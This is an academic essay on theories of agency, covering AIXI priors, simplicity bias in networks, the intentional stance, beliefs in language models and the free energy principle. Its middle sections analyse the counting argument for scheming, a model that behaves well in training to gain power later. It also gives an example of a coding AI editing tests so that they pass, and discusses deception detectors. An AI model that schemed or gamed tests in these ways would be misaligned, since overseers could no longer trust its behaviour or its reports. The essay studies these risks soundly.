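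Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, investigated how much AIXI depends on the reference machine, and described their results as "entirely negative". Hutter had earlier proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal over all computable environments. If a rival does better than a policy in some environment, the two must act differently after some history. Another computable environment produces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the policy's action and 0 forever if it doesn't. The rival does worse in that environment, so the policy is still Pareto optimal.

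They also constructed what they call a dogmatic prior, which can keep AIXI following any policy that a program can carry out, such as doing nothing. A suitable reference machine gives most of the weight to an environment that looks exactly like AIXI's ordinary mixture of environments while the agent follows the policy, but never gives reward again once the agent departs from it. AIXI then follows the policy for as long as its expected reward stays above a small threshold. It can't discover that rewards would continue after a departure, because it would have to depart to find out. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, AIXI could remain stuck with a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing by coin toss.

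The machine that produces this behaviour can run an ordinary machine's programs with few extra bits, only 10 when the threshold is 0.001. Translating in the other direction takes more bits, because the translator must also describe the chosen policy.

So for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, we can choose a universal machine that makes the policy's Legg–Hutter score as close as we like to the maximum. We can also make the score close to zero by choosing a machine that gives nearly all the weight to an environment where the policy's first action ends all reward and any other first action brings full reward forever. AIXI can score near zero in the same way if we keep the machine that defines AIXI and change only the one that defines the measure.

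Solomonoff's predictor is less vulnerable because it sees the next bit whatever it predicted. An agent sees only the consequences of what it does, so a bad prior can keep it from having the experience that would correct that prior. Leike and Hutter discuss agents that explore more and do well in the long run with any reference machine, but these agents must sometimes take actions that they expect to be very damaging or dangerous. A natural reference machine would also help. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to define one by how easily universal machines can simulate each other, but the distribution he was looking for does not exist. So the claim that a superintelligence would act like AIXI predicts very little about its actions until somebody specifies the machine and the rewards.

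Considering every computable environment also restricts which utility functions an agent can use. AIXI's rewards have an upper limit. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) examines agents without one, whose utility is a computable function of what they perceive. If such an agent gives every computable environment some probability, in roughly Solomonoff's way, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. If utility has no lower limit either, expected utility is always undefined.

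This happens because short programs can specify enormous numbers. Adding 10 bits to a program divides its weight by 1,024 but may multiply the utility it produces by far more. The sum therefore contains infinitely many terms of at least 1, so it does not converge. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) had already proved in a simpler setting that the expected utility of a computable utility function converges if and only if the function is bounded.

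De Blanc suggests that the simplest solution may be to bound the utility function, and that another is to use a smaller set of environments. Some utility functions create a different problem because they leave the agent with no best policy. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes one for which the agent should eventually take a certain action, but would always do better to wait one more step. The paper excludes such cases by requiring utility functions to be continuous.

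### Networks that can represent almost anything

Neural networks are computable, so none is universal in Solomonoff's sense. However, around 1989 mathematicians proved that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as we like. This *universal approximation* result shows that suitable weights exist for each such function, but not which weights training will find.

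*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) examined this in a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible inputs and therefore 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions, almost all of which the network could express. But when the researchers chose the weights at random, the most common functions were all simple, meaning that a standard compression method could greatly shorten the list of their outputs.

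*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this bias explains successful learning by varying its strength. The networks' preference for simple functions weakens as their random starting weights become more spread out. They were trained on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training data perfectly, and a learner that chose among these at random did no better than chance. The network with the strong bias predicted simple functions well, and the one with the weaker bias did significantly worse. Both did poorly on very complex functions.

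The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. In the strongly biased network, each extra bit also roughly halved a function's probability, so the two effects cancelled and no level of complexity dominated. In the weakly biased network, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but this wasn't enough to offset the huge number of complex functions.

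These probabilities describe networks before training, and *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) asks whether any of the initial bias remains visible afterwards. A related question is how much the usual training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), contributes. SGD repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on small batches of examples. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, compared it with choosing at random among all the weights that fit the training data. Their smallest network, which classified handwritten digits, had the following accuracy on new images:

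| Training images | Typical random weights that fit | Weights found by SGD | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 27.4 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 11.7 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 6.7 |

Guessing among ten digits would give 10% accuracy, so even random weights that fit 30 images do much better than chance. Choosing weights at random favours some functions over others, because many more settings of the weights produce them. SGD adds another bias, which matters most when data are scarce. The gap shrank between 30 and 600 images for every network and data set that Pakman and colleagues tried, although in some cases it grew slightly between 300 and 600. Their networks were small and their weights could take only two values, so the results may not carry over to large models.

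Mingard and colleagues compare their networks to Solomonoff's learner because both allow for every function and are strongly biased towards simple ones. Sterkenburg doubts that the comparison helps. For any computable prediction method, some choice of reference machine and finite limits on computation makes it count as an approximation of Solomonoff's. The claim that networks approximate Solomonoff induction therefore rules out nothing unless someone fixes the machine first. The finding that certain networks are biased towards functions that a particular compression method can shorten does rule out some results, so Mingard's experiments could have refuted it.

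*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) identifies another gap. In classical learning theory, a learner provably generalises if it chooses from a simple enough class of models. Recent explanations of neural networks rely instead on the simplicity of individual models, but lack a proof connecting that simplicity to generalisation.

Goldblum and colleagues use a kind of theorem that does apply to individual models. If a classifier with a 1,000-bit description has learned from 100,000 examples, then with 99% confidence its error rate on new data of the same kind is at most about 6 percentage points above its training error rate. But the theorem works for any weighting of classifiers chosen before seeing the data, including one that favours complicated classifiers. Favouring simple classifiers is useful here because, empirically, training on real data tends to produce networks with short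 descriptions.

### The counting argument for scheming

One argument about AI risk depends on which functions training finds. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith considers whether advanced AI systems might scheme, meaning behave well during training as a strategy for gaining power later. A system with almost any long-term goal could have a reason to scheme, whereas a non-schemer needs more specific goals. Among the possible systems that would do well in training, schemers therefore far outnumber non-schemers, so training seems likely to produce a schemer.

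*Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the general form of a counting argument: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. An inductive bias could be such a reason. Carlsmith distinguishes two versions of the counting argument for scheming. The strict version treats the number of possible schemers as a direct guide to their probability, which assumes that training is about equally likely to find each individual model. The "hazy" version, which Carlsmith calls "unprincipled and informal", is that we don't know which class of models training favours, and there are many possible schemers, so we should take the possibility of scheming seriously.

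The strict version's equal weights are a problem regardless of how networks learn, because they depend on how we divide up the possibilities. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of drawing 1,000 balls from an urn. The chance of drawing no black balls is 1 in 1,001 if every number of black balls is equally likely, but 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ if every sequence of colours is equally likely. Goals are even harder to count. The fine individuation discussed earlier changes the conclusion here, because someone who divides "collect stamps" into a separate goal for each country multiplies the number of schemers without changing anything about training.

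Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that similar reasoning gives the wrong answer about ordinary networks. Of the functions that fit the training data, far more fail on new data than fit it, so a counting argument would predict that networks nearly always fail on new data, but they usually don't. The experiments by Mingard and colleagues support this objection, since a function chosen uniformly at random performs at chance and a trained network can do much better.

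A defender of the counting argument can drop the assumption of equal weights and say how strongly training favours simple models. Suppose there are a million possible schemers for every other model that does well, and training halves a model's probability for each extra bit in its description. The odds are then about 1,000 to 1 in favour of getting a schemer if schemers need 10 more bits than the others, roughly even if they need 20, and about 1,000 to 1 against if they need 30.

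The number of possible goals may not matter under such a bias, because a model's description has to include its goal, and in Solomonoff's scheme the weights of all possible goals add up to at most 1, however many there are. The outcome then depends on whether a goal that leads to scheming, together with the ability to plan and hide it, takes fewer bits to describe than the motives the developers intended. Someone who expects scheming has to assume that the intended motives are complicated by comparison, while someone who doesn't has to assume that planning and concealment add many bits. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that the extra computation scheming requires would lead training to favour a non-schemer, even if that model were substantially worse in other respects. The experiments on small networks measure none of these quantities.

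The comparison with ordinary networks is a weaker objection to the hazy version. One reply to Belrose and Pope is that engineers spent years learning how to make networks generalise, so success today doesn't show that the earlier worry was unreasonable, and nobody has yet had the same practice at preventing scheming. Mingard's results give this reply some support, because the useful bias depended on how the researchers set the starting weights. But the standard settings worked without any special technique for keeping the functions simple.

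Belrose and Pope's objection works well against the strict argument, but it can't show that scheming is unlikely. Researchers usually check whether a network generalises by testing it on new examples from the same source as its training data. A schemer would pass this test too, because it behaves well whenever its situation resembles training. To infer good motives from good test results, we need to assume that the bias towards functions that predict new images also favours the intended goals over other goals that produce the same behaviour in training.

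## The intentional stance since 1971: ascribing beliefs and goals by predictive success

Anyone who worries that an AI system might scheme assumes that it can have motives. Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) offered an account of beliefs and desires that doesn't require looking inside the system. All that matters is how well we can predict the system's behaviour by ascribing them to it. We can try to predict anything this way, so Dennett had to explain why the account doesn't imply that everything has beliefs.

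### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Someone playing chess against a computer can predict its next move in three ways. From the *physical stance*, the player uses the laws of physics to trace the electric currents through the machine. From the *design stance*, the player follows the program's instructions and assumes the machine works as intended. From the *intentional stance*, the player asks which move would be best for someone who can see the board and wants to win. Physics would give the right answer in principle, but nobody could do the calculation. Dennett thought the best programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. Looking for the best move is much easier but also riskier, because it fails if the machine breaks down or the program plays badly.

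Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gave rules for ascribing particular beliefs and desires. The basic rule is to ascribe the ones the system ought to have. It ought to believe whatever is true, relevant to its interests and available from its experience. It ought to desire what is good for it, which for people includes survival, food and comfort, and whatever it believes is the best way to get these. We then assume that it acts rationally, and lower our expectations where it falls short. Exceptions need a special explanation, such as a lie or an illusion that led to a false belief.

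Without rules for ascribing beliefs and desires, we could adjust them to fit any behaviour. A man standing under a tree might believe that it is raining and want to stay dry, or believe that it is sunny and want some shade. Asking him helps only if he wants to tell the truth. Dennett's answer is that natural selection has generally made people's beliefs and desires suit their circumstances. He thought we could even work out what creatures on another planet want by studying the dangers and resources around them. We have no such starting point for an AI system, which needn't want food, comfort or even survival.

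The psychologist B. F. Skinner suspected that explanations of this sort are empty because they fit the data too easily. Dennett replied by predicting that if we asked a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five. This prediction could turn out false, so it isn't empty. But it would hold equally well for any Martians we could talk to, so its success isn't evidence of how a mathematician's brain does arithmetic. Dennett therefore called intentional theory "vacuous as psychology", because it takes rationality for granted and its successes don't confirm any particular account of how a system works inside.

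### The lectern and the thermostat

In *True Believers*, Dennett argues that correctly predicting a thing's behaviour from ascribed beliefs and desires isn't enough to make it a believer, because then everything would be one. His example is the lectern in his lecture room. Suppose it believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. We would always be right to predict that it stays put, but Dennett points out that these ascriptions give us no predictive power that we didn't already have. We knew that the lectern would do nothing, and chose its beliefs and desires to match. If it had slid towards the door, we could have said that it wanted to leave.

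Ascribing beliefs to a lectern adds nothing to the prediction that it won't move, but taking the intentional stance towards a chess computer rules out most of its possible moves. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, estimated that the stance can usually eliminate ninety percent of the legal ones. If every legal move was equally likely beforehand, this gives about 3.3 bits of information per move, or about 130 bits over a game of forty moves.

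A thermostat is a borderline case. Saying that it believes the room is too cold is useful for someone who knows nothing about its wiring, but an engineer can do without it. Dennett was willing to grant it about half a dozen beliefs, but he doubted that they could be about heat, because the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. An improved thermostat might also see people shivering, work out that Winnipeg is cold in December, and buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs that it could do without a redesign, which narrows down what its internal states could be about. Dennett thought that people are much further along the same scale, and that there is no point on it where real belief begins.

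Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a test that a thermostat fails. If we connect it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it turns on the cooling when the room gets cold, which makes the room colder. A person who wanted a warm room and knew about the new wiring would switch the air conditioner off. So "it wants the room to be warm" does make predictions about a thermostat, and in this case the prediction is wrong. "It closes a switch when the temperature drops" correctly predicts what the thermostat does with either machine attached.

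### Patterns that physics would miss

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised the possibility that we ascribe beliefs only because we can't predict behaviour well from physics. Martians who could predict everything we do from the motions of particles, as an engineer can predict a thermostat, would not need to ascribe beliefs to us. Whether we have beliefs therefore seems to depend on who is predicting our behaviour.

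Dennett replied that these Martians would be missing something objective. Suppose they predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. Countless other movements, including other people's, would have had the same effect on the market, and Martians who don't see this have missed a real pattern. The pattern also makes some predictions remarkably easy. If a woman is on the phone with someone who is bringing the boss home to dinner and will pick up some wine, a person who overhears her can predict that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle. To make the same prediction, the Martians have to calculate the whole journey, including the braking that prevents a collision five miles away.

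We can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it would predict behaviour is a matter of fact. In 1971 Dennett claimed only that we can usefully treat some machines as if they had beliefs. By 1981 he held that anything we can reliably predict in this way, across a large range of behaviour, is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word".

According to *Real Patterns*, data contain a real pattern if we can describe them more briefly than by listing every item, as we could with the robot that seldom switched direction. Dennett's example is a picture of 900 dots in which ten black columns alternate with ten white ones, with some dots changed at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, whereas listing the exceptions to the rule takes about 80 bits if there are 9 and about 735 if there are 225. With 450 exceptions, the list takes about 905 bits, so there is no longer a pattern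 by this test. We can also leave out the list and accept some errors. "Black and white bars, with a quarter of the dots wrong" is a very short description, and anyone who uses it to bet on the next dot will still make money.

Dennett's larger example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off at each step depending on how many of their eight neighbours are on. A configuration of roughly ten trillion cells could contain a universal computer programmed to play chess. Predicting its next move from the grid's rule would require updating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who realises that the configuration is playing chess can predict the move by looking for a good one.

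So Dennett can deny that everything is equally a believer, because ascribing beliefs to most things predicts no better than a simpler description. But the comparison has the same weakness as Solomonoff's prior, since the length of a description depends on the language. "It wants to win at chess" is short only in a language that has words for wanting and chess. One remedy is to add the length of the program that translates a system's physical states into beliefs and moves. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) raises a different problem, that Dennett's interpretation of simple high-level models as compressed versions of a system's detailed behaviour fits poorly with what data scientists do. Other researchers have since developed mathematical measures of agency from comparisons like Dennett's.

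### Does a rock run every program?

The view that having a mind means running the right program faces a similar charge of emptiness. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system runs every *finite-state automaton* without inputs. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for moving from one to the next. If it has no inputs, its current state alone determines the next one.

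Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument that it does, using a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Light and gravity from its surroundings keep affecting the rock, so it is never in the same total physical state twice. Call its states during the seven minutes s₁ to s₇. To have the rock run an automaton that alternates between A and B, we define A as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and B as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆". The rock then goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A. We could get any other sequence by grouping the states differently. Since no state of the rock repeats, no grouping can lead to a contradiction. Similarly, no two purchases conflict if bread on Monday and bread on Tuesday are different goods.

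John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor Wordstar. As the philosopher Oron Shagrir notes, these claims would imply that a human and a rock have the same functional organisation.

The wall has the same defect as the lectern. To find out what it will "type" next, we would have to run Wordstar somewhere else and then choose a grouping of the wall's states to match. Chalmers raises a different objection, that a machine runs a program only if it would also have followed the program's rule from states it never entered. He also requires the steps it does take to be reliable, but a slight change in the rock's surroundings could have sent it into some other state. Putnam's grouping matches a record of one run, whereas a program covers every state the machine might be in. In the same way, the three recorded movements of the robot with the coloured lamp covered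 only part of its 42-entry policy.

Chalmers concedes that requiring the right counterfactual behaviour doesn't by itself rule out that a rock runs an automaton. Suppose the rock has a part that reliably goes through a series of states (a clock) and a part that stays wherever someone sets it (a dial). With the dial at 1, we match the clock's states to the automaton's run. If that run misses some of the automaton's states, we match the clock's states at setting 2 to a run that starts from one of them, and so on until every state is covered. The rock would then make the right transition from every state, so it runs every automaton that takes no inputs. Chalmers replies that these automata are too simple to describe a mind, because no input can change what they do.

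Adding inputs helps less than one might expect, because a system that records all its inputs and has a dial implements every automaton with the same outward behaviour. For example, if a device with such a record and a dial prints 0 whatever number it receives, it counts as running a program that checks whether each number is prime and then prints 0 either way.

Chalmers therefore requires the parts of a program's state to correspond to separate parts of the physical system, which have to affect each other as the program specifies. A system could still fake this if every part recorded the state of every other part, but a fake with three parts would triple in size at every step. After 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger, which is impossible for any realistic system. Chalmers admits that his definition still counts these impossibly large fakes as running the program, and that it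 may exclude some real computers because they move data around in memory. Even so, his definition shows that "this system runs that program" can be a demanding claim.

*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) returns to a weaker version of Putnam's result, in which every open system goes through, over a limited period, the sequence of states that an automaton would go through on a given run. The dispute is then about whether a system's experience could depend on things it would have done but didn't. Tim Maudlin had argued that it couldn't, since disabling an idle part of a machine shouldn't change what the machine experiences. But whichever side is right about experience, an argument about what an AI system will do in a new situation needs such counterfactuals.

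### What the stance contributes to arguments about AI risk

Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, have used Dennett's view to define agency. On this definition, a system is an agent to the extent that we can reliably predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. This replaces the obscure question of whether the system is *really* an agent with one that observation can help to answer.

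Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, accepts this as an account of what people mean by agency but denies that it can support the case for AI risk. That case holds that an AI system might cause human extinction after its release because it is pursuing the wrong goal. Under the proposed definition, saying that the system has this goal means only that predictions based on the goal succeed. Those predictions may have succeeded in every situation observed so far, but none of those situations involved human extinction. Shah asks why we should expect them to succeed in one that does.

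One reply is to require that the ascription keep predicting behaviour in new situations. It is unlikely to do so unless it reflects the processes that produce the system's behaviour. Under this definition, we therefore look for facts about the system's mechanism and training that would make our predictions carry over.

This reply concedes almost everything to Shah, who argued that the case for risk needs further evidence, such as details of the mechanism, trends across AI systems or the inductive biases of training. The definition now serves only as a guide to which evidence matters. It is also harder to use as a premise, because if being an agent includes behaving predictably in new situations, we can't establish that a system is an agent from its past behaviour and then infer how it will behave in new ones.

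Dennett's own work further supports Shah, because it describes how a long record of success can fail to settle the most important prediction. In *Real Patterns*, Brown and Jones each develop an interpretation of a woman called Ella. Both predict her behaviour well over many years, with some mistakes. Brown's interpretation then implies that she will kill herself, while Jones's implies that she won't. Whoever is wrong can treat this as one more error, like an earlier mistake about whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett thinks there may be no further fact about which interpretation was correct.

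The same could happen with an AI system that writes code. "It wants to solve the user's problem" and "it wants the tests to pass" predict the same behaviour as long as solving the problem is the only way to pass the tests. The predictions differ when the system can edit the tests, and researchers can set up that situation and see what happens. They can't do that for a catastrophe, so they need some other reason to prefer one interpretation.

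The intentional stance can also work in unprecedented situations. Dennett imagines the US secretary of state announcing that he is a paid agent of the KGB. Nothing like this had ever happened, but we can predict dozens of consequences, from his removal pending an investigation to letters to newspapers. We can trust these predictions because we have independent reasons to think that people keep pursuing familiar aims in strange circumstances. People share an evolutionary history and have similar brains, and we have seen them cope with many other surprises. For an AI system, training might play the part of evolution, but someone has to argue that the goals it produces would persist in situations unlike those in training.

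Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about agents that succeed when their environment changes. Suppose an agent makes nearly the best possible decision after each of a large range of changes, and knows which change has occurred. If we know its goal, we can use its choices to work out an approximate model of what causes what in the parts of the environment that matter to it.

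Suppose an agent chooses between two treatments, and a hidden factor determines which one works. We vary the probability of this factor and see when the agent switches treatments. At that point the agent must rate the two about equally, so we can infer how effective it believes they are. The rewired thermostat fails the theorem's condition because it doesn't adjust to the change.

Success across many such changes is therefore much better evidence of something like beliefs than success in one setting. But the theorem assumes we already know the goal. Levine notes that we can't recover both the goal and the model of the world from behaviour alone, because many pairs of them produce the same behaviour. This is the same problem as in the example of the man under the tree. The theorem also doesn't show whether the agent stores the model in any recognisable form.

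### Do language models believe anything?

*Interpretationism* is the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it has them and is rational. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) applies this view to language models. Ascribing attitudes to them can be an efficient way to predict what they will write, including in response to other prompts. The question is again whether describing a model as a librarian, with a mind of its own, predicts its behaviour better than describing it as a library, which only passes on what people have written.

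In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein consider both interpretationism and the rival view that beliefs and desires are representations inside the system. They find suggestive evidence that language models plan when they play games, but leave open whether the models have the kind of beliefs and desires that complex plans of action require. Games are a sensible place to look because having a goal rules out most of the available moves, as it does for Dennett's chess computer.

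The case is easier to make for language agents, which are language models combined with programs that let them store information and act on it. Such an agent may store its plans and memories as sentences and consult them before acting. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) finds that a wide range of theories of belief and desire imply that language agents can have both, although theories that require a human-like internal constitution may not. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about many AI systems, using broad definitions under which a desire can be a representation of a target state or a ranking of possible states.

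These conclusions don't imply much about welfare or moral status. Dennett introduced intentional systems partly because we can identify them without first deciding whether a machine is conscious or morally responsible. If desire means only what the stance requires, a chess computer desires to win. To conclude that losing is bad for it, we would also have to assume that frustrating such a desire harms whatever has it.

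Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further than most in what they call the "whole hog" view. According to *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), they think ChatGPT knows, believes, desires and wonders about things, because people make sense of chatbots by ascribing all these attitudes together. The paper objects that Cappelen and Dever don't explain what ChatGPT's communicative intentions could be. Readers can understand a sentence's public meaning even when nobody intended to communicate it, so a chatbot's output can be meaningful without any attitudes behind it. Understanding that output therefore isn't much evidence that the chatbot has a mind.

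Another objection is that holding information isn't the same as believing it. We might say that a language model knows that Paris is the capital of France because it gives the right answer. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that belief is a particular kind of representation with its own standards of correctness, and that a system could represent facts without believing them. Dennett made a related point in 1971 about a sheikh who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but can't read English. An interpretationist would ask whether a language model uses its information to guide a wide range of behaviour, which the sheikh could not do with his encyclopaedia.

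*AI and World Models* (2026) treats users' intentional stance towards language models as a dangerous mistake that comes from a human instinct to see a mind in anything that can hold a conversation. That instinct may well explain why people adopt the stance so readily, but it doesn't refute interpretationism, because an instinctive prediction can still be accurate. A critic would need to show that the predictions fail, or that some simpler description predicts behaviour as well.

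To test a lie detector on a language model, researchers need examples in which they know that the model said something it didn't believe. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) finds the intentional stance useful for identifying such examples, but often harder to apply to language models than to people or animals. Changing the context easily changes what a model seems to believe, and models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If a model contradicts something it said earlier, it may be lying, it may have changed its mind, or it may be writing lines for a character.

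It may therefore make more sense to ascribe beliefs and goals to a character in one conversation than to the model as a whole. Using the stance, we could predict that character very well and still know little about how the model will behave in the next conversation, where it may play someone else. This is a problem for anyone who infers scheming from a model's behaviour in a single conversation, because a schemer has to keep the same goal throughout training and act on it later.

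## The free energy principle since 2005: a principle for everything that persists

The free energy principle began as a proposal about what happens inside a system, a question Dennett's stance leaves open. In the early 2000s the British neuroscientist Karl Friston suggested that brains work out what is causing their sensations by minimising *variational free energy*, a quantity that statisticians already used for approximate reasoning. By 2013 he was arguing that we can describe anything that keeps its form over time as doing the same, whether or not it has a brain.

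### Free energy in a two-state example

Suppose someone wakes up, sees a wet pavement and wonders whether it rained overnight. Before looking, they gave rain a 50% chance. Rain leaves the pavement wet 80% of the time, and on dry nights a street cleaner wets it 20% of the time. The chance of rain and a wet pavement is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%, and the chance of a dry night and a wet pavement is 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%. The total chance of a wet pavement is 50%, so the correct probability of rain after seeing one is 40/50, or 80%. Statisticians call this the exact *posterior*.

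The *surprise* of an observation is −log₂ of its probability, so the wet pavement has a surprise of 1 bit. In the form that Levine gives, the variational free energy of a belief q after an observation x is

F(q, x) = KL(q ‖ posterior) + surprise of x.

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the belief q is from the posterior. For each possible state, we divide q's probability by the posterior's and take the logarithm, then average these logarithms, weighted by q's probabilities. The result is zero if q matches the posterior and positive otherwise.

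| Belief that it rained | Gap from the posterior (bits) | Surprise (bits) | Free energy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.20 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 50% | 0.32 | 1 | 1.32 |
| 80% | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 95% | 0.14 | 1 | 1.14 |

Free energy is never less than the surprise, and the exact posterior has the lowest free energy. If a simple brain could hold only two beliefs about rain, 50% and 95%, it would minimise free energy by choosing 95%.

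We can also calculate free energy without knowing the posterior, by averaging log₂ q minus log₂ of the joint probabilities (the 40% and the 10%). For the 50% belief this is −1 + 2.32 = 1.32, as before. This saves no work with two states, but with 30 yes-or-no unknowns the exact posterior requires a sum over about a billion combinations, and minimising free energy within a simple family of beliefs avoids that sum. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026), which applies Friston's principle to product design, points out that machine-learning engineers use the same quantity with its sign reversed.

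An agent can reduce surprise only by acting to change what it sees next, because changing a belief can't reduce the surprise of a pavement it has already seen. Friston went beyond statistics by including this role for action.

### From brains to everything with a boundary

Friston's early argument was informal. Random disturbances tend to break up any organised thing, so a thing that lasts must keep returning to a small set of typical states. A fish spends its life in water, so being on the river bank is a surprising state for it, and it must avoid such surprising states to survive.

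To make this precise, he borrowed the *Markov blanket* from the theory of probabilistic networks. It is a set of variables that, once known, makes two other sets of variables independent of each other. For a cell, the membrane is the blanket, and the two other sets are the chemistry inside and the surroundings. If we knew the exact state of the membrane, we could learn nothing more about the inside by studying the surroundings. The blanket has *sensory* states, which the inside doesn't directly affect, and *active* states, which the outside doesn't directly affect.

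First, if the whole system has settled into a *steady state*, meaning that the probability of each of its states no longer changes, we can write its average motion as movement towards more probable states plus circulation among equally probable ones. Second, each state of the blanket has a corresponding average internal state and a range of likely external states, so we can read the internal state as a belief about what is outside. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2021) conclude in *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* that "anything that exists is actively seeking evidence for its existence".

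Even a stone in the sun may count as having beliefs in this sense. Each temperature of its surface goes with a typical temperature inside the stone and another in the air, so the stone's interior "encodes a belief" about the air. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, accept this sort of consequence. They write that a thing models, in a "very trivial sense", whatever it interacts with. They add that the relation is symmetrical, so a thing's environment is also an agent that models the thing, which means that the air has beliefs about the stone. They also describe the theory as a formal version of the truism that "on average, systems will do what it is that they do on average".

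The meaning of "surprise" has changed. The wet pavement was surprising under somebody's model of rain and street cleaners, a model that could have been wrong. A fish on the bank is surprising relative to how fish actually spend their time, even if no one expects anything. Anything that lasts will have little of this second kind of surprise, because we define its typical states as the ones it is usually in.

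### The principle, the algorithm and the neurons

People use "free energy" to refer to the general principle, an algorithm called active inference, and particular claims about neurons. The principle is a proposed theorem that systems meeting certain conditions behave as if they minimised free energy. If the proof is sound, no observation of a fish can refute the theorem, although a fish may not meet its conditions.

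*Active inference* is a procedure for choosing actions. The agent has a model of how its actions affect the world and a *goal distribution* g, which gives high probability to the observations it prefers. It scores each policy by its *expected free energy*, which is the average of −log g over the observations it expects, minus the information it expects those observations to provide about the hidden state of the world, and chooses a policy with a low score. An engineer can build an agent that uses this procedure, which is itself neither true nor false. The claim that mice explore mazes by active inference, however, is a hypothesis, and a rival algorithm might predict their behaviour better.

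The best-known claim about neurons is *predictive coding*. In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published a model in which higher areas of the visual cortex predict the activity of lower areas, which send back only the errors. The model could be false, and it predates Friston's principle, so evidence for it doesn't count as evidence for the principle. Byrnes (2023), in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, accepts that the cortex makes predictions and learns from its errors, and calls that hypothesis substantive. He rejects extending it to the whole brain, including the brainstem circuit that regulates heart rate.

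The active inference algorithm doesn't follow from the principle either, because it relies on beliefs about the future, whereas the principle relates a system's present internal states to its present surroundings. In *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023), which defends the principle, Leventov concedes that the literature "papers over" this transition. He prefers to treat active inference as a theory inspired by the principle, with the agent's goals as an extra assumption.

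### The dark room

If organisms minimise surprise, why don't they find a dark, quiet room and stay there? Suppose an agent can sit in such a room, where it is certain to see blackness, or go outside, where it will see one of eight equally likely sights. By its own predictions, it expects 0 bits of surprise in the room and 3 bits outside, so to minimise surprise it stays in the room and eventually starves.

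The standard answer is that the agent should measure surprise against its goal distribution instead of its predictions, and should also value information. Suppose each sight outside reveals which of eight equally likely situations the agent is in, which is worth 3 bits, while the blackness reveals nothing. The policy with the lower score wins:

| How the agent scores its options | Dark room | Outside |
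|---|---|---|
| Surprise under its own predictions | 0 | 3 |
| Surprise under goals that give blackness 1 chance in 1,024 | 10 | 3 |
| The same, minus information gained | 10 | 0 |
| Surprise under goals that give blackness a 3/4 chance | 0.4 | 5 |
| The same, minus information gained | 0.4 | 2 |

The agent goes out if its goals make blackness unlikely and stays in if they favour it, even with the value of information counted. So the answer removes the absurd prediction, but only because the theorist has chosen a goal distribution that suits an animal that goes outside, and would choose a different one for an animal that hides in burrows.

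This distribution is a utility function in different notation, so it can be chosen just as freely. In Levine's translation, the utility of a run of observations is the sum of log g over those observations. Conversely, any bounded utility function on observations is log g for some g, apart from a constant. The walker with an umbrella had utilities of 10 for staying dry with free hands, 8 for carrying the umbrella and 0 for getting soaked. Raising 2 to each of these powers gives 1,024, 256 and 1, and dividing by their total gives goal probabilities of about 80%, 20% and 0.08%. With a 30% chance of rain, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected surprise of 3.3 bits and taking it has 2.3. The walker therefore still takes it, and the options differ by 1, as their expected utilities did.

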